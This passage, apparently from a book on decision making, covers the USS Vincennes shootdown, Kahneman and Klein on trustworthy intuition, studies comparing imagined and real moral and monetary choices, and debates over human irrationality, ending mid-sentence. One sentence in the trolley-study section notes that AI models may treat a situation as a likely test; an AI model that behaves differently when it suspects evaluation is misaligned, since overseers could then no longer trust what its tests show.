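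*Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) gives more detailed figures from a related analysis. When officers were working out what was happening, 87% of the exchanges of information involved matching events to something they had seen before, and another 12% involved putting together a story to explain events that did not fit. When they chose what to do, 94% of the time they recognized an applicable tactic from the rules of engagement, which define when a ship may use force.

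That last figure may be due as much to the Navy's planning as to expertise. Planners had made many of the decisions in advance, so an officer who had identified an aircraft as hostile already knew the permitted responses. Misidentifying an aircraft could then lead directly to a mistaken attack.

Experienced crews did make such mistakes in simulators. Morrison and colleagues report that the crews sometimes mixed up the numbers of two aircraft or remembered a climbing aircraft as descending. Some kept their first judgment of a threat regardless of what they learned later.

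### The USS Vincennes

On July 3, 1988, the *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. Seven minutes later the ship's missiles hit it, killing all 290 people on board. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) compared the crew's testimony with the ship's recordings. The military was investigating its own conduct and did not have the aircraft's flight recorders, but the inquiry's main findings contradict what the crew believed.

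| | What the crew believed | What the recordings and other data showed |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | An Iranian F-14 fighter | An airliner sending a civilian identification code |
| Height | Descending | Climbing steadily, to about 13,500 feet |
| Path | Turning to attack | Inside its assigned air corridor |

The misidentification began when an operator briefly picked up a military transponder code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. Aircraft transponders send these codes in answer to radar queries. Flight 655 did not send this one. The operator's equipment was still pointed at the area around the airfield, so the signal may have come from a military aircraft on the ground. He announced an F-14. One officer suggested that the aircraft might be civilian, but nobody else questioned the identification.

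Other cues seemed to fit. The aircraft had come from an airfield that the Iranian air force also used, was flying towards the ship, and did not answer repeated warnings. All of that was true, but an airliner on its way to Dubai could easily have done the same.

The crew also had reasons to expect an attack. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and intelligence reports had warned of trouble around the July 4 holiday. In the month before, US ships in the region had issued 150 challenges to aircraft, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. A crew that learned from those encounters would expect a challenged aircraft to be military. But the challenges were a poor guide to air traffic as a whole, because ships had little reason to challenge airliners they could easily identify. More than 1,700 commercial flights passed through Oman's air traffic control in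 one week that July.

The captain, Will Rogers, had told his superiors that he would attack at 20 nautical miles unless the aircraft turned away, but he held off at that distance, partly because the aircraft was not sending out the radar signals he would expect from an attacker. When it was between 12 and 15 miles away, an officer began calling out that it was descending. Rogers's main adviser on air defence passed this on without checking the display in front of him, which would have shown that the aircraft was climbing. The adviser later said of the men reporting to him, "I had no reason to doubt them."

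In the recognition-primed model, an unexpected cue should make people reconsider, as the heat and quiet did for the fire captain. The *Vincennes* crew had such a cue available but reported its opposite. Two Navy medical specialists suggested that combat stress and fatigue had led to "scenario fulfillment", in which people who are sure what is happening reject or misread whatever does not fit. This is plausible, and narrowed attention under threat would have made it worse, but the specialists proposed it after the event and could not test it. The ship's layout may also have contributed. The fire captain could feel the heat himself, while Rogers was following the gunboats on a large screen that did not show altitude, and relied on what others told him over a crowded voice circuit.

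Senior officers disagreed about how much the false reports mattered. General George Crist, the regional commander, thought the report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was probably not decisive, since an aircraft at that height could still have attacked and Rogers had very little time. Both defended Rogers's decision given the information he had. Crowe had repeated some of the errors in public. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, he first announced that the aircraft had been diving outside its normal corridor.

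Spending longer comparing the options would not have corrected these errors. Firing and holding fire were both obvious options, and the choice depended on how likely the aircraft was to be hostile. Someone needed to check the evidence for that, which would have taken seconds on one display. Klein (1995), in *Naturalistic Decision Making and Wildland Firefighting*, reviewed 25 poor decisions and found that lack of experience was by far the most common cause. In some cases, though, the problem was similar to the crew's, and people who had all the information they needed explained away each clue that they were wrong.

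Morrison and colleagues later tested a prototype display designed to make such errors less likely. It plots each aircraft's height and distance over time, and lists the evidence for and against treating it as a threat. In a simulator, eight experienced teams identified more of the critical aircraft and ships early on, asked for clarification less often, and took more defensive actions against imminent threats when they had a version of this display. The results are encouraging, but they do not directly show that the teams would have attacked fewer harmless aircraft.

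### When intuition deserves trust

Much of Daniel Kahneman's work as a psychologist had shown that intuitive judgments go wrong, while Gary Klein had spent much of his career showing how experts use them well. They worked together for several years and were surprised to find that they mostly agreed. They concluded that an expert's intuition deserves trust when two conditions hold. The environment must be regular enough to provide reliable cues, and the person must have had a good chance to learn them through long practice and quick, clear feedback.

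An environment can be regular even when its outcomes are uncertain. Good poker players still lose hands, but they learn which bets are favourable. By contrast, political experts did no better than ordinary newspaper readers at long-range forecasts, because the events were too hard to predict from anything they could learn. Feedback can also be misleading. One early twentieth-century doctor seemed to be good at predicting which patients would develop typhoid, but he was infecting them himself by examining their tongues with unwashed hands.

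People cannot reliably judge their intuitions by how confident they feel. Confidence often depends on whether the evidence fits together, even when there is little of it or it all comes from one source. On the *Vincennes*, several people repeating that the aircraft was an F-14 could sound like several pieces of evidence, although the identification had come from a single reading.

City firefighters meet both conditions fairly well. Fire behaves in physically regular ways, and commanders often learn within a minute whether they were right. At a fire in a plastics factory, one commander expected the smoke to turn white within 30 to 60 seconds if the water was reaching the main fire. The smoke did not turn white, so he concluded that the fire was deeper inside. But commanders get much less feedback about options they never try. Someone who always takes the hose through the front door may become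 very good at it without learning when another way in would be better.

The conditions apply to particular tasks, so a person can be an expert in one task and not in another. Kahneman and Klein give the example of firefighters in a skyscraper whose structural supports have lost their heat protection in an unexpected way. The pumping station crews were in a similar position because long experience of ordinary fires had not taught them how to fight the one they faced.

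The *Vincennes* does much worse on this test. Its radar measured the aircraft's height accurately, but many other cues were unreliable because Iranian military aircraft had used civilian codes and air routes. The crew had trained extensively, including in an exercise where they had to pick out attacking aircraft from ordinary traffic, but the ship had deployed early and missed two of the usual exercises for the region. It had never been in combat. Warning off real aircraft would not have taught the crew much either, because an aircraft that turns away gives little sign of whether its pilot meant to attack. The crew were skilled at operating the system but had had little chance to learn how to recognize an airliner during a battle.

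These conditions are easier to apply after a disaster than before one. Rogers had great confidence in his team, and investigators found the ship's training satisfactory. The conditions also offer no guidance on what to do when an intuition is untrustworthy and time is short. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared professionals' judgments with those of simple formulas. The formulas were better in 63 studies, the professionals were better in 8, and there was no clear difference in the rest. But building a formula requires many similar cases with known outcomes, which may not exist for a rare emergency.

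The person on the fourth floor may feel sure the smell is burnt toast, because each time they smelled it before, they quickly found out that it was. But they have had almost no chance to learn which cues distinguish burnt toast from a fire on the stairs.

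## Imagined choices and real ones

Few people have smelled smoke from a serious fire, so the easiest way to learn what people would do is to describe a fire and ask them. A survey could turn the smoke table into a short story and ask readers whether they would take the stairs or wait. Researchers can't start a fire to check the answers, so they have compared imagined and real choices about electric shocks, children's meals and money instead.

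### Answering a question and facing a choice

The forum post *What can thought-experiments do?* argues that people who hear a dilemma described almost never face the same decision as someone who is actually in it. In its example, Alice sees a child drowning in a pond and can save the child only by ruining her expensive shoes. Bob hears the story and has to say what he would do. He faces the same decision as Alice only if his options correspond one for one to hers and he ranks them in the same order.

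Imagined choices usually don't match real ones, because Bob, who is only imagining the choice, can refuse to answer. Alice faces the real choice and has to save the child or leave the child, and doing nothing counts as leaving. Only the rules of the hypothetical require Bob to answer, and he may prefer to break them if both answers are unpleasant to imagine. According to the post, people avoid answering by questioning the assumptions, asking what a word means or objecting to hypothetical questions in general, although they would let the same things pass in an easier case.

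Bob's answer also covers a whole class of situations, because he imagines only a few details of the pond, the child and the shoes. Similarly, "I would take the stairs" covers wide and narrow stairs, faint haze and thick black smoke. The person in the building is on one particular staircase and can see what it is like. Bob therefore has some reason to answer with a rule he would like to live by, which may be a poor prediction of what he would do.

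The post also simplifies Alice's position by giving her only two options. At a real pond there might be a rope or a stronger swimmer nearby, so she may well have more options than Bob. Both arguments are good reasons to expect imagined and real choices to differ, but neither lets us predict by how much or in which direction.

### Puzzles with the loopholes closed

People who invent decision puzzles usually rule out practical solutions such as ropes and strong swimmers. Critics think this removes much of what people are good at. If someone is late for a date, a theorist could work out how long to wait, but most people would send a text message. One critic proposed that inventors first try to turn each new puzzle into a parlour game for ordinary people, with about ten dollars at stake. If this proved impossible, the inventor would have learned something about the puzzle.

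Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, agreed that some famous puzzles never occur in real life in their pure form, but he defended simple models because they make a problem mathematically clear. He doubted that people who get a simple imaginary case wrong would do better by starting with a complicated real one. Others who defended closed puzzles compared them to controlled experiments, in which a scientist changes one thing and holds everything else fixed.

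The Monty Hall problem, named after an American game-show host, is a good test of both positions. A prize is behind one of three doors. The contestant picks a door, the host opens a different, empty one, and the contestant may then switch to the last door. Switching wins two times in three, provided the host knows where the prize is and must always open an empty door and offer the switch. The real Monty Hall did not have to do this, and if a host offered the switch only to contestants who had already picked the prize, switching would always lose.

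Someone who refuses to switch because they distrust the host has missed the point of the puzzle, but that distrust might have helped them on the show. A closed puzzle can therefore test whether people reason correctly from the premises, which is what Yudkowsky wanted from it, but it is much less useful for predicting what they will do when they have to work out the premises.

### One mouse or five

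The trolley problem is the best-known closed puzzle in moral psychology. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, built a version that people could face in a laboratory. Students first rated how appropriate it was to sacrifice one person for several in ten imagined dilemmas. One to two weeks later, each student came to the laboratory and saw two cages wired to an electroshock machine, one holding five mice and the other holding one. The experimenter said that the five mice would get a very painful but nonlethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse instead. No mouse received a shock, and the researchers told the students so immediately afterwards.

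Of the 192 students who made this choice, 16% did not press the button. In a separate group of 83 who only read about the cages, 34% said they would not press it. People were therefore more willing to harm one mouse to spare five when they believed they might really be doing it.

Students' answers to the ten earlier dilemmas predicted what they said they would do about the imagined mice. Each extra unit of preference for the greater good multiplied the odds of pressing the button by about 2.1. For the real mice the figure was 1.35, an increase that chance could easily explain. In the real choice, though, students who had favoured the greater good in the earlier dilemmas pressed the button sooner, doubted their decision less and felt less uncomfortable.

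Personality measures showed a similar gap. Students who scored higher on a scale of psychopathic traits were more willing to sacrifice one person in the imagined dilemmas, as earlier research had found, but their scores did not predict what they did to the mice. Some psychologists had taken the earlier findings as a sign that people who choose the greater good lack empathy. The mouse study does not support that idea for real behaviour.

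### What the mouse study can support

Finding a statistically significant link in one group but not in another does not show that the two links differ. Critics who compared them directly in 2019 found no significant difference. In their reply, *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, Bostyn and Roets (2019) accepted that the study could not settle this, since it had less than a 50% chance of detecting even a medium-sized difference. They still thought the data suggested a weaker link in the real case, and calculated that the real group alone had at least a 97% chance of revealing a link if it were as strong as the imagined one.

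That calculation seems to understate the uncertainty. The published figures for the real mice are compatible with a true value from about 0.7 to 2.7, which includes 2.1. The study did not find that imagined dilemmas predict real choices, but it did not rule out a useful link.

The two groups also differed in ways other than whether the mice were real. The students in the laboratory had a clock running and an experimenter in the room. They had also answered the ten dilemmas at least a week before, while the others went straight from the dilemmas to the imagined mice. The second group may therefore have wanted to be consistent, which could explain part of the stronger link in the imagined version.

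Colman, Gold and Pulford, in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, object that most trolley research is about what people judge to be right, not what they would do. The mouse study did not measure whether participants thought pressing the button was right. Someone can think an act is permissible and still be unable to do it, so a gap between the ten ratings and the decision to press the button might reflect the difference between judgment and action rather than between imagined and real choices. Bostyn and Roets agree that moral judgments are worth studying for their own sake, partly because people use them to judge one another's character, but maintain that theories of moral behaviour also need evidence about behaviour.

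Colman and colleagues also doubt that the students believed in the shocks. Only 12 students said they were completely sure no shock would come, and leaving them out did not change the results. But on average the students put the chance of no shock at 55%. Many were therefore choosing between a possible shock to five mice and a possible shock to one, and the doubt may have made it easier to press the button. The same problem arises with AI models that treat a situation as a likely test.

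### Real choices can go either way

In an earlier experiment by Gold, Colman and Pulford, people could stop five children in a Ugandan orphanage from losing a meal by making one other child lose a meal. The table compares the results with those of the mouse experiment.

| Choice | Said they would intervene | Intervened |
|---|---|---|
| Shock to one mouse instead of five | 66% | 84% |
| One child loses a meal instead of five (British participants) | 91% | 80% |
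| One child loses a meal instead of five (Chinese participants) | 73% | 49% |

When the meals were real, people were less willing to intervene than they had predicted, the opposite of what happened with the mice. Bostyn and Roets point out that the experiment paid for the meals, so the children gained whatever anyone chose, and that the children were on another continent and would not feel the effects for weeks. Any of these differences might explain the reversal, but the experiments differed in too many ways to identify which.

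In research by the neuroscientist Oriel FeldmanHall and her colleagues, people said they would give up more money to spare someone a mild electric shock than they gave up when the shocks and money were real. Colman and colleagues connect this with what George Loewenstein calls the hot-cold empathy gap, the tendency of calm people to underestimate how much a strong feeling will affect them. This explanation is plausible, but it does not predict which feeling will most influence a choice. That feeling may have been the attraction of the money in this research and distress at the sight of five animals about to suffer in the mouse study.

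Moral judgments can also change when the decision is real. Gold, Pulford and Colman (2014), in *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real*, staged a dilemma in which quiz players stood to lose their winnings. People who watched the decision being made judged it differently from people who read about it. In later work with the children's meals, the same researchers found that participants thought it more acceptable to click a switch than to drag one child's photograph into the path of the threat, but found no clear difference in how often people did each. People who thought an act was right were still more likely to do it.

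### Shocking a person

Bostyn and a larger team then ran the experiment with people instead of mice. Two volunteers would receive a painful but safe shock unless the participant chose to shock a third volunteer instead. The shocks were real, which removes the main doubt about the mouse study. An early version of the paper, *Beyond Hypotheticals*, covered 438 participants. The later version, *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* (Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues, 2025), covers 794 in two studies.

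This time, answers to imagined dilemmas did predict real choices. The paper calls the link moderate, while Bostyn's article for a general audience, *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*, calls it "only very modest". Either way, a larger study with real harm to people found a link that the mouse study had missed. It made no significant difference whether participants acted close up or from a distance, or whether the people at risk were men or women.

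After watching the shocks, participants faced the same choice again, and about a third of them switched. According to Bostyn, people's first decision didn't help predict their second. Two thirds of people can choose the same way twice even if the two choices are unrelated. For example, if 80% of people shock the single volunteer in each round, and the choices are independent, 32% will switch.

Most of those who switched wanted to share the pain more evenly. A decision table with "one person shocked" and "two people shocked" as its outcomes would be identical in both rounds, yet by the second round some volunteers had already suffered. Savage could have handled this by describing the outcomes more fully, but the experimenters learned which details to add only by running the experiment and asking people for their reasons. Some participants thought pain was easier to bear in company, so the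 person sitting alone should be spared. Others did not want to be responsible for choosing a victim and preferred to leave the seating to fate.

A person who could ignore one set of reasons in a questionnaire may find them hard to ignore with three people in the room, and so choose differently. A single choice, even a real one, is therefore weak evidence of a fixed moral principle. Switching for this reason does not make the first choice a mistake or the second one insincere.

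Dickinson (2026), in *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, looked for a link over a much longer period. He gave 15 new dilemmas to 301 people who had answered life-and-death trolley questions online four to five years earlier. In the new dilemmas, the trolley would destroy other participants' $1 bonuses. People who had consistently minimized deaths in the earlier questions were about 13 percentage points more likely to consistently minimize bonuses lost. People who had earlier let the trolley kill the larger group were also more likely to let it destroy the larger number of bonuses, but the evidence was weaker. On three other measures, the link was not statistically significant.

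Even a small link is notable after four years, although losing a dollar is far less serious than losing a life. As in the mouse study, dark personality traits were poor predictors of harmful choices with real consequences. People who did well on a test of cognitive reflection, which rewards checking a tempting first answer, were less likely to destroy more bonuses than necessary.

### Larger stakes

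Money is easier to study because an experimenter can make the same choice imaginary or real and change nothing else. In *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* (2002), the economists Charles Holt and Susan Laury gave people ten choices between two gambles. The safer gamble paid $2.00 or $1.60, and the riskier one $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher prize rose from 10% in the first choice to 100% in the last. Someone who cared only about the average payoff would take the safer gamble in the first four choices and the riskier one in the rest.

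With these small real prizes, people chose the safer gamble about five times. Holt and Laury then multiplied every prize by 20, 50 or 90. At 90 times the original stakes, the safer gamble paid $180 or $144, and the riskier one $346.50 or $9. People still made an average of 5.3 safe choices when those prizes were imaginary, but 7.2 when they were real. People imagining the large prizes seem not to have anticipated how cautious they would be if the prizes were real.

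Only a few dozen people faced the two highest levels of real stakes, and everyone had made the low-stakes choices first. Other economists objected that this order might explain some of the increase in caution. Holt and Laury ran a new experiment in 2005 that avoided this problem, and again found that larger real prizes made people more cautious while larger imaginary ones did not.

Television has offered much larger prizes than most researchers can afford. In *Deal or No Deal*, a contestant owns a sealed case containing an unknown sum and opens other cases to rule out the sums inside them. From time to time a "banker" offers to buy the contestant's case. In *Deal or No Deal? Decision Making under Risk in a Large-Payoff Game Show*, Post, van den Assem, Baltussen and Thaler (2008) studied 151 contestants in the Netherlands, Germany and the United States. The top prize in the Dutch version was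 €5 million.

Contestants took more risks after the game had gone very badly or very well. One Dutch contestant, Frank, had opened most of the valuable cases and was left with an even chance of €10 or €10,000. He turned down a guaranteed €6,000, more than the gamble's average payoff, and went home with €10. A decision table for that last choice would not include the prizes he had already lost. Earlier events evidently influence people even when large sums are at stake, as they influenced the participants in the shock study.

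The researchers also had students play the game for real but much smaller prizes. Earlier luck influenced the students' choices in the same way, and their choices hardly changed when the prizes were ten times larger. This seems at odds with Holt and Laury's results. One explanation is that people judge a sum against the others in the same game, so €6,000 seems small to someone who had hoped for millions.

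The British game show *Golden Balls* ended with a choice that resembles a laboratory game. Two contestants each secretly chose to split or steal a jackpot. If both split, each got half. If only one stole, that person got everything, and if both stole, neither got anything. Stealing never paid less than splitting, whatever the other person did. Van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler (2012) found in *Split or Steal?* that 53% of contestants split, although the average jackpot was more than $20,000. They split more often when the jackpot was small by the show's standards, even if it was still a substantial sum.

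This is good evidence that low stakes are not the only reason people cooperate in laboratories. But the contestants had volunteered for television, had just promised each other to split, and knew their families would be watching. People making the same choice in private might steal more often.

### From laboratory games to life outside

Even people who make real choices in a laboratory may choose differently elsewhere. This is a question of external validity, the extent to which a result from a test or experiment holds in the situations it is meant to apply to.

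Some games predict behaviour outside the game, especially when the two are closely related. In Peru, Dean Karlan (2005) had borrowers from a lending programme play a game in which one person could send money to another, who then decided how much to return. Borrowers who returned more were more likely to repay their loans over the following year, but those who sent more were less likely to repay, perhaps because sending money is also a gamble. Ernst Fehr and Andreas Leibbrandt (2011) found that Brazilian fishermen who contributed more to a common pot in a game also made larger holes in their shrimp traps, which let young shrimp escape and left more for everyone who shared the fishing ground.

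Games work less well as a measure of how kind someone is in general. In *On the External Validity of Social Preference Games* (2019), Matteo Galizzi and Daniel Navarro-Martinez had people play several standard games about sharing and trust, then arranged for the same people to be asked for help or donations. Generosity in the games was only weakly related to how people responded to the requests, or to how generous they reported having been in the past.

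The setting can also change how the same people behave. John List (2006), in *The Behavioralist Meets the Market*, found that sports-card dealers offered a generous price in a laboratory usually gave better cards in return. At a real card market, where buyers could not easily check the quality, many dealers took the generous price and handed over poor cards. Dealers who expected to see their customers again behaved better, which suggests they cared about their reputations as well as fairness.

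Imagined choices predict real ones best when the sums are small, the odds are stated and people have made many similar choices before. They become less accurate as the sums grow, because people underestimate how cautious they would be. Choices in games with real money are best at predicting behaviour that closely resembles the game, such as repaying a lender, and poor at predicting unrelated kinds of generosity. Answers to moral dilemmas help somewhat in predicting who is more likely to act, but they predict how many people will act unreliably, since the real number was higher than the answers suggested in one experiment and lower in another.

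The choice on the fourth floor has several of the features that make imagined answers unreliable. The stakes are very high, few people have faced anything like it, and the description leaves out things the person would see, hear and feel. None of these experiments put the person choosing in serious danger, and the experiments on fear mostly used mild fear. If 70% of people in a survey said they would wait behind a shut door, a fire service would be unwise to assume that 70% of residents would stay in their flats during a real fire.

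## When a choice can be called irrational

People often choose differently from how they said they would, and many of their choices break the rules of decision theory. Psychologists and philosophers have disputed since the 1970s whether that makes them irrational. Most of the dispute concerns laboratory questions that are much simpler than the decisions people face in a fire.

The best-known example is about an imaginary woman called Linda. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and as a philosophy student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. People were asked whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported in 1983 that about 85% thought the second more likely. But every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second cannot be more likely.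 Likewise, a fire on the stairs that began in the meter cupboard cannot be more likely than a fire on the stairs.

Probability theorists call this the conjunction rule. Anyone who satisfies Savage's axioms obeys it, because they act on one consistent set of probabilities.

### From a broken rule to a bad reasoner

The usual argument from such results to human irrationality runs as follows:

1. The rule is the right standard for the task.
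2. The person understood the task as the experimenter did.
3. The task represents choices that matter outside the laboratory.
4. The person broke the rule.
5. So the person reasons badly.

It is usually easy to check whether someone broke the rule. Nearly all the disagreement is about the other premises and whether the conclusion follows.

### Who sets the standard

In *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?*, first published in 1981, the philosopher Cohen (2008) thought psychologists risked underestimating people. He pointed out that the same students who do badly in psychologists' experiments go on to run the institutions of modern civilization.

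In *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?*, Stich (1985) reconstructs, in order to attack it, Cohen's main argument that experiments could never show people to be irrational. Cohen argues that our only evidence for a rule of good reasoning is our intuitions about particular cases. Philosophers build a theory of how people ought to reason by reducing those intuitions to a few principles. Psychologists who want to describe people's underlying ability to reason have to start from the same intuitions and reduce them in the same way, so the two theories must agree. Cohen accepts that people make mistakes, but he compares these mistakes to slips of the tongue, which don't show that a speaker has the wrong grammar.

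Stich replies that the comparison with grammar works against Cohen. French and Korean speakers have different grammars, and neither is the correct one. If people's basic ways of reasoning differ too, Cohen's method produces several standards. He could call each standard right for the people who have it, or he could side with the majority. But most people ignore some well-established statistical facts, such as the tendency of extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones. Stich would give more weight to what experts accept. That works well for this example, since statisticians agree, but experts have disagreed about Savage's axioms since he published them.

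Allais's puzzle shows how an informed person can reject an axiom. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Savage himself once made these choices, but his sure-thing principle forbids the combination. The two pairs differ only in an 89% chance of a result that both options share, which is $1 million in the first pair and nothing in the second.

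In 1974 the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky showed people arguments for Savage's answer and for Allais's. People found Allais's argument at least as convincing and did not tend to move towards Savage's answer. If they had broken the axiom only because they misunderstood it, a clear explanation should have changed their minds. This makes it hard to describe everyone who breaks the axiom as confused, though it does not refute the axiom.

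The conjunction rule has fewer opponents, but Gigerenzer (1996), in *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*, denies that it is a general standard for single events. Some statisticians apply probability only to how often something happens in a long series of cases. Linda is one person, so in their view the question about her has no mathematically correct answer.

Kahneman and Tversky (1996), in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, call this "normative agnosticism" and consider it far too permissive. They argue that it is surely a mistake to give a 99% chance both to an event and to its not happening, and that any given person is less likely to die within a week than within a year, whatever the exact figures. Gigerenzer answers that someone asked which is more likely for a dying patient may sensibly take the question to mean "this week or later in the year". According to *Gigerenzer's normative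 critique of Kahneman and Tversky*, his position is milder than his opponents suggest. He accepts that there may be standards for single events, but objects that psychologists assumed a particular one without defending it.

The objection about single events is much weaker when people bet. Most people in Kahneman and Tversky's research would rather bet that Linda is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller, even though the second bet wins whenever the first does. Most also made the same kind of choice in a dice game with real money. Even someone who doubts that probabilities apply to Linda has good reason to choose the bet that wins in more cases. The conjunction rule is therefore a sound standard for these tasks, while people can reasonably dispute the sure-thing principle even when the odds are known.

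### What people thought the question meant

Even if the standard is right, people may have answered a different question. Gigerenzer points out that "probable" can mean "plausible" in ordinary English, and that listeners fill in what a speaker leaves unsaid. In the studies he cites, between 20% and 50% of people seem to have read "Linda is a bank teller" as "Linda is a bank teller and not a feminist". On that reading, choosing the feminist bank teller breaks no rule of probability. He regards such inferences as a sign of intelligence, because people need them to understand one another.

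Tversky and Kahneman tested this explanation in 1983 by changing the first description to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement". The share of people who broke the rule fell from 85% to 57%. Misunderstanding therefore seems to explain part of the result, but more than half of the participants still gave the wrong answer.

Asking about numbers of people instead of probabilities made a larger difference. Kahneman and Tversky described a health survey of 100 men and asked how many had had a heart attack, and how many were over 55 and had had a heart attack. 25% of people gave a higher number for the second group, compared with 65% when the questions asked for percentages. Reversing the order of the questions reduced the error rate to 11%.

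Gigerenzer agrees with Kahneman and Tversky about this effect but interprets it differently. He thinks researchers should explain when people reason well instead of counting their failures. Kahneman and Tversky think counting individuals makes it obvious that one group lies inside the other, so people notice the rule and correct themselves.

Kahneman and Tversky asked separate groups of students about 1,000 women who fitted Linda's description. Students asked only about bank tellers typically estimated that there were between 13 and 20, while those asked only about feminist bank tellers typically estimated more than 50. Gigerenzer objects, correctly, that no individual student contradicted themselves. But Kahneman and Tversky compare the experiment to a drug trial, which can show that one drug works better even though no patient takes both. As a group, the students clearly did not base their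 answers on one consistent picture of how many such women there are.

Researchers can also judge which interpretation is sensible by looking at who adopts it. If choosing the feminist bank teller reflected a more intelligent reading of the question, we might expect better students to choose it more often. When psychologists gave the problem to 150 university students, 81% chose the feminist bank teller. Those students averaged 82 points lower on the SAT, a US college entrance test, than the students who followed the rule.

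A problem about a medical test gave the opposite result. One person in 1,000 has a disease, and the test always detects it but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. Of 1,000 people, about 50 healthy people and the one who is ill will test positive, so someone who tests positive has only about a 2% chance of being ill. Students who gave a very high figure, because they relied on the test and ignored how rare the disease is, had higher SAT scores than those who answered close to the standard 2%.

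Test scores therefore can't settle which answer is right. Able students may also be better at guessing what the person who set the question wants. The British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss*, which draws on research by Stanovich, West and others, reports correlations of only about 0.20 to 0.35 between intelligence and performance on many of these reasoning tasks. Burgoyne et al. (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, also ask whether tests of rationality measure anything distinct from the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

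### From the laboratory to a verdict on people

Researchers in other social sciences usually ask whether a result from student volunteers applies to anyone else. The psychologist Lola Lopes complains that people seldom ask this about research on biases, and that writers present human incompetence "as a fact, like gravity". Collins quotes her complaint in *The Rhetoric of Irrationality*.

The selection task, a puzzle from the psychologist Peter Wason, shows how much people's reasoning can depend on a problem's subject matter. People see four cards and choose which to turn over to test a rule, such as "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". The right choices are the vowel and the odd number, since only those cards could break the rule. Stich reports that only five of 128 university students solved an equivalent problem about circles. But when envelopes replaced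 the cards and the rule was that a sealed envelope must have a fivepenny stamp, 22 of 24 people got it right. Someone who fails with abstract cards might therefore still be good at checking that every fire door in a building is shut.

Other errors matter outside the laboratory. Kahneman and Tversky report that when people say they are 90% sure of an answer, they may be right only about 75% of the time. They argue that a patient would be justifiably upset to learn that a surgeon who was "99% confident" of a recovery was right only three times in four when that confident. Overconfidence also affects medical diagnoses and economic forecasts, though it depends heavily on how hard the questions are and disappears for very easy ones.

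Cohen suggested that even mistakes on tasks that matter might be slips, but at least some of them must come from lasting differences in how people think. Performance on several of these tasks is moderately correlated (0.25 to 0.40). If all the mistakes were momentary lapses, a person who made one would be no more likely than anyone else to make another.

People may also go wrong before they start reasoning, by considering only part of the problem. Dawes (2000), in *A theory of irrationality as a "reasonable" response to an incomplete specification*, notes that people are much worse at producing a logical conclusion than at recognizing one. This fits the Linda results, since many people follow the rule once something draws their attention to it. They do make an error, but better wording alone might prevent it.

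Defenders of human reasoning can take such explanations too far. Kahneman once joked that his critics recognized only two kinds of error, pardonable ones by subjects and unpardonable ones by psychologists. The critics also rarely question a standard when most people meet it. Their opponents can be one-sided too. Gigerenzer (2018) accuses behavioural economists of blaming every departure from the theory on a flaw in the mind, never on a flaw in the theory.

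The argument can therefore support limited conclusions, such as that many people misjudge combined events when nothing draws their attention to the overlap, but not the general claim that people are irrational. It also doesn't apply directly to a real fire, because the person on the fourth floor isn't facing a task with a known right answer.

### Does "ought" imply "can"?

Philosophers often appeal to the principle that "ought" implies "can", meaning that people have a duty to do something only if they can do it. Nobody can satisfy Savage's axioms completely. Checking 100 yes-or-no beliefs for consistency by trying every combination would mean going through about 10³⁰ combinations, which would take a computer 40,000 years at a billion billion per second. Better methods are often much faster, but still too slow for someone in a smoky hallway.

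The principle is a poor defence of most mistakes on the Linda problem, since students of modest ability sometimes get the answer right, but it is more relevant to emergencies. One complaint in *Cognitive Illusion Controversy* is that psychologists in Kahneman and Tversky's tradition implicitly treat limited reasoning power as irrationality. Theorists who want to avoid this have proposed several ways to judge people with limited time and ability.

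The simplest approach is to keep the ideal as a measure without treating it as a duty. If a chess program shows that a grandmaster's move was slightly worse than the best one, it doesn't follow that the grandmaster should have found the best move. An ideal chooser's methods can also work badly for a real person, because careful comparison takes time. In a large world, there may be no ideal to measure against. Brighton and Gigerenzer argue that uncertainty can undermine the existence of a best response.

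In *Realistic Decision Theory* (2004), the philosopher Paul Weirich seeks standards that real people can use. He starts from rules for ideal choosers, such as maximizing expected utility, and adapts them for people with limited abilities in difficult circumstances. On the fourth floor, the adapted rules might allow for the lack of a precise probability and the shortage of time. It is hard to know how much they should allow for. Nobody can see through a stairwell door, so it is fair to allow for not knowing where the fire is, but allowing for every careless mistake would leave nothing to criticize.

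Gigerenzer and others who study ecological rationality judge a simple rule by how well it fits the environment in which people use it. The rule does not have to be consistent with everything else a person believes. "Shut the door and wait" may work well in a concrete building with good fire doors and badly in one where fire spreads quickly. This approach explains why a crude rule can be better than a calculation, but people do not always know which environment they are in.

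Stich describes a toad that quickly learns to avoid a foul-tasting millipede but will go on swallowing metal pellets rolled past it until it is too full to jump. Eating small moving things suits the toad's natural habitat but not the laboratory. A resident who follows the rule from a previous building may make the same kind of mistake. Even if the rule was ecologically rational in the old building, that does not help the resident in the new one.

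### Resource rationality

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, try to explain human thinking as the best use of limited computing power. In a simplified form, the idea is to choose the method h* that satisfies

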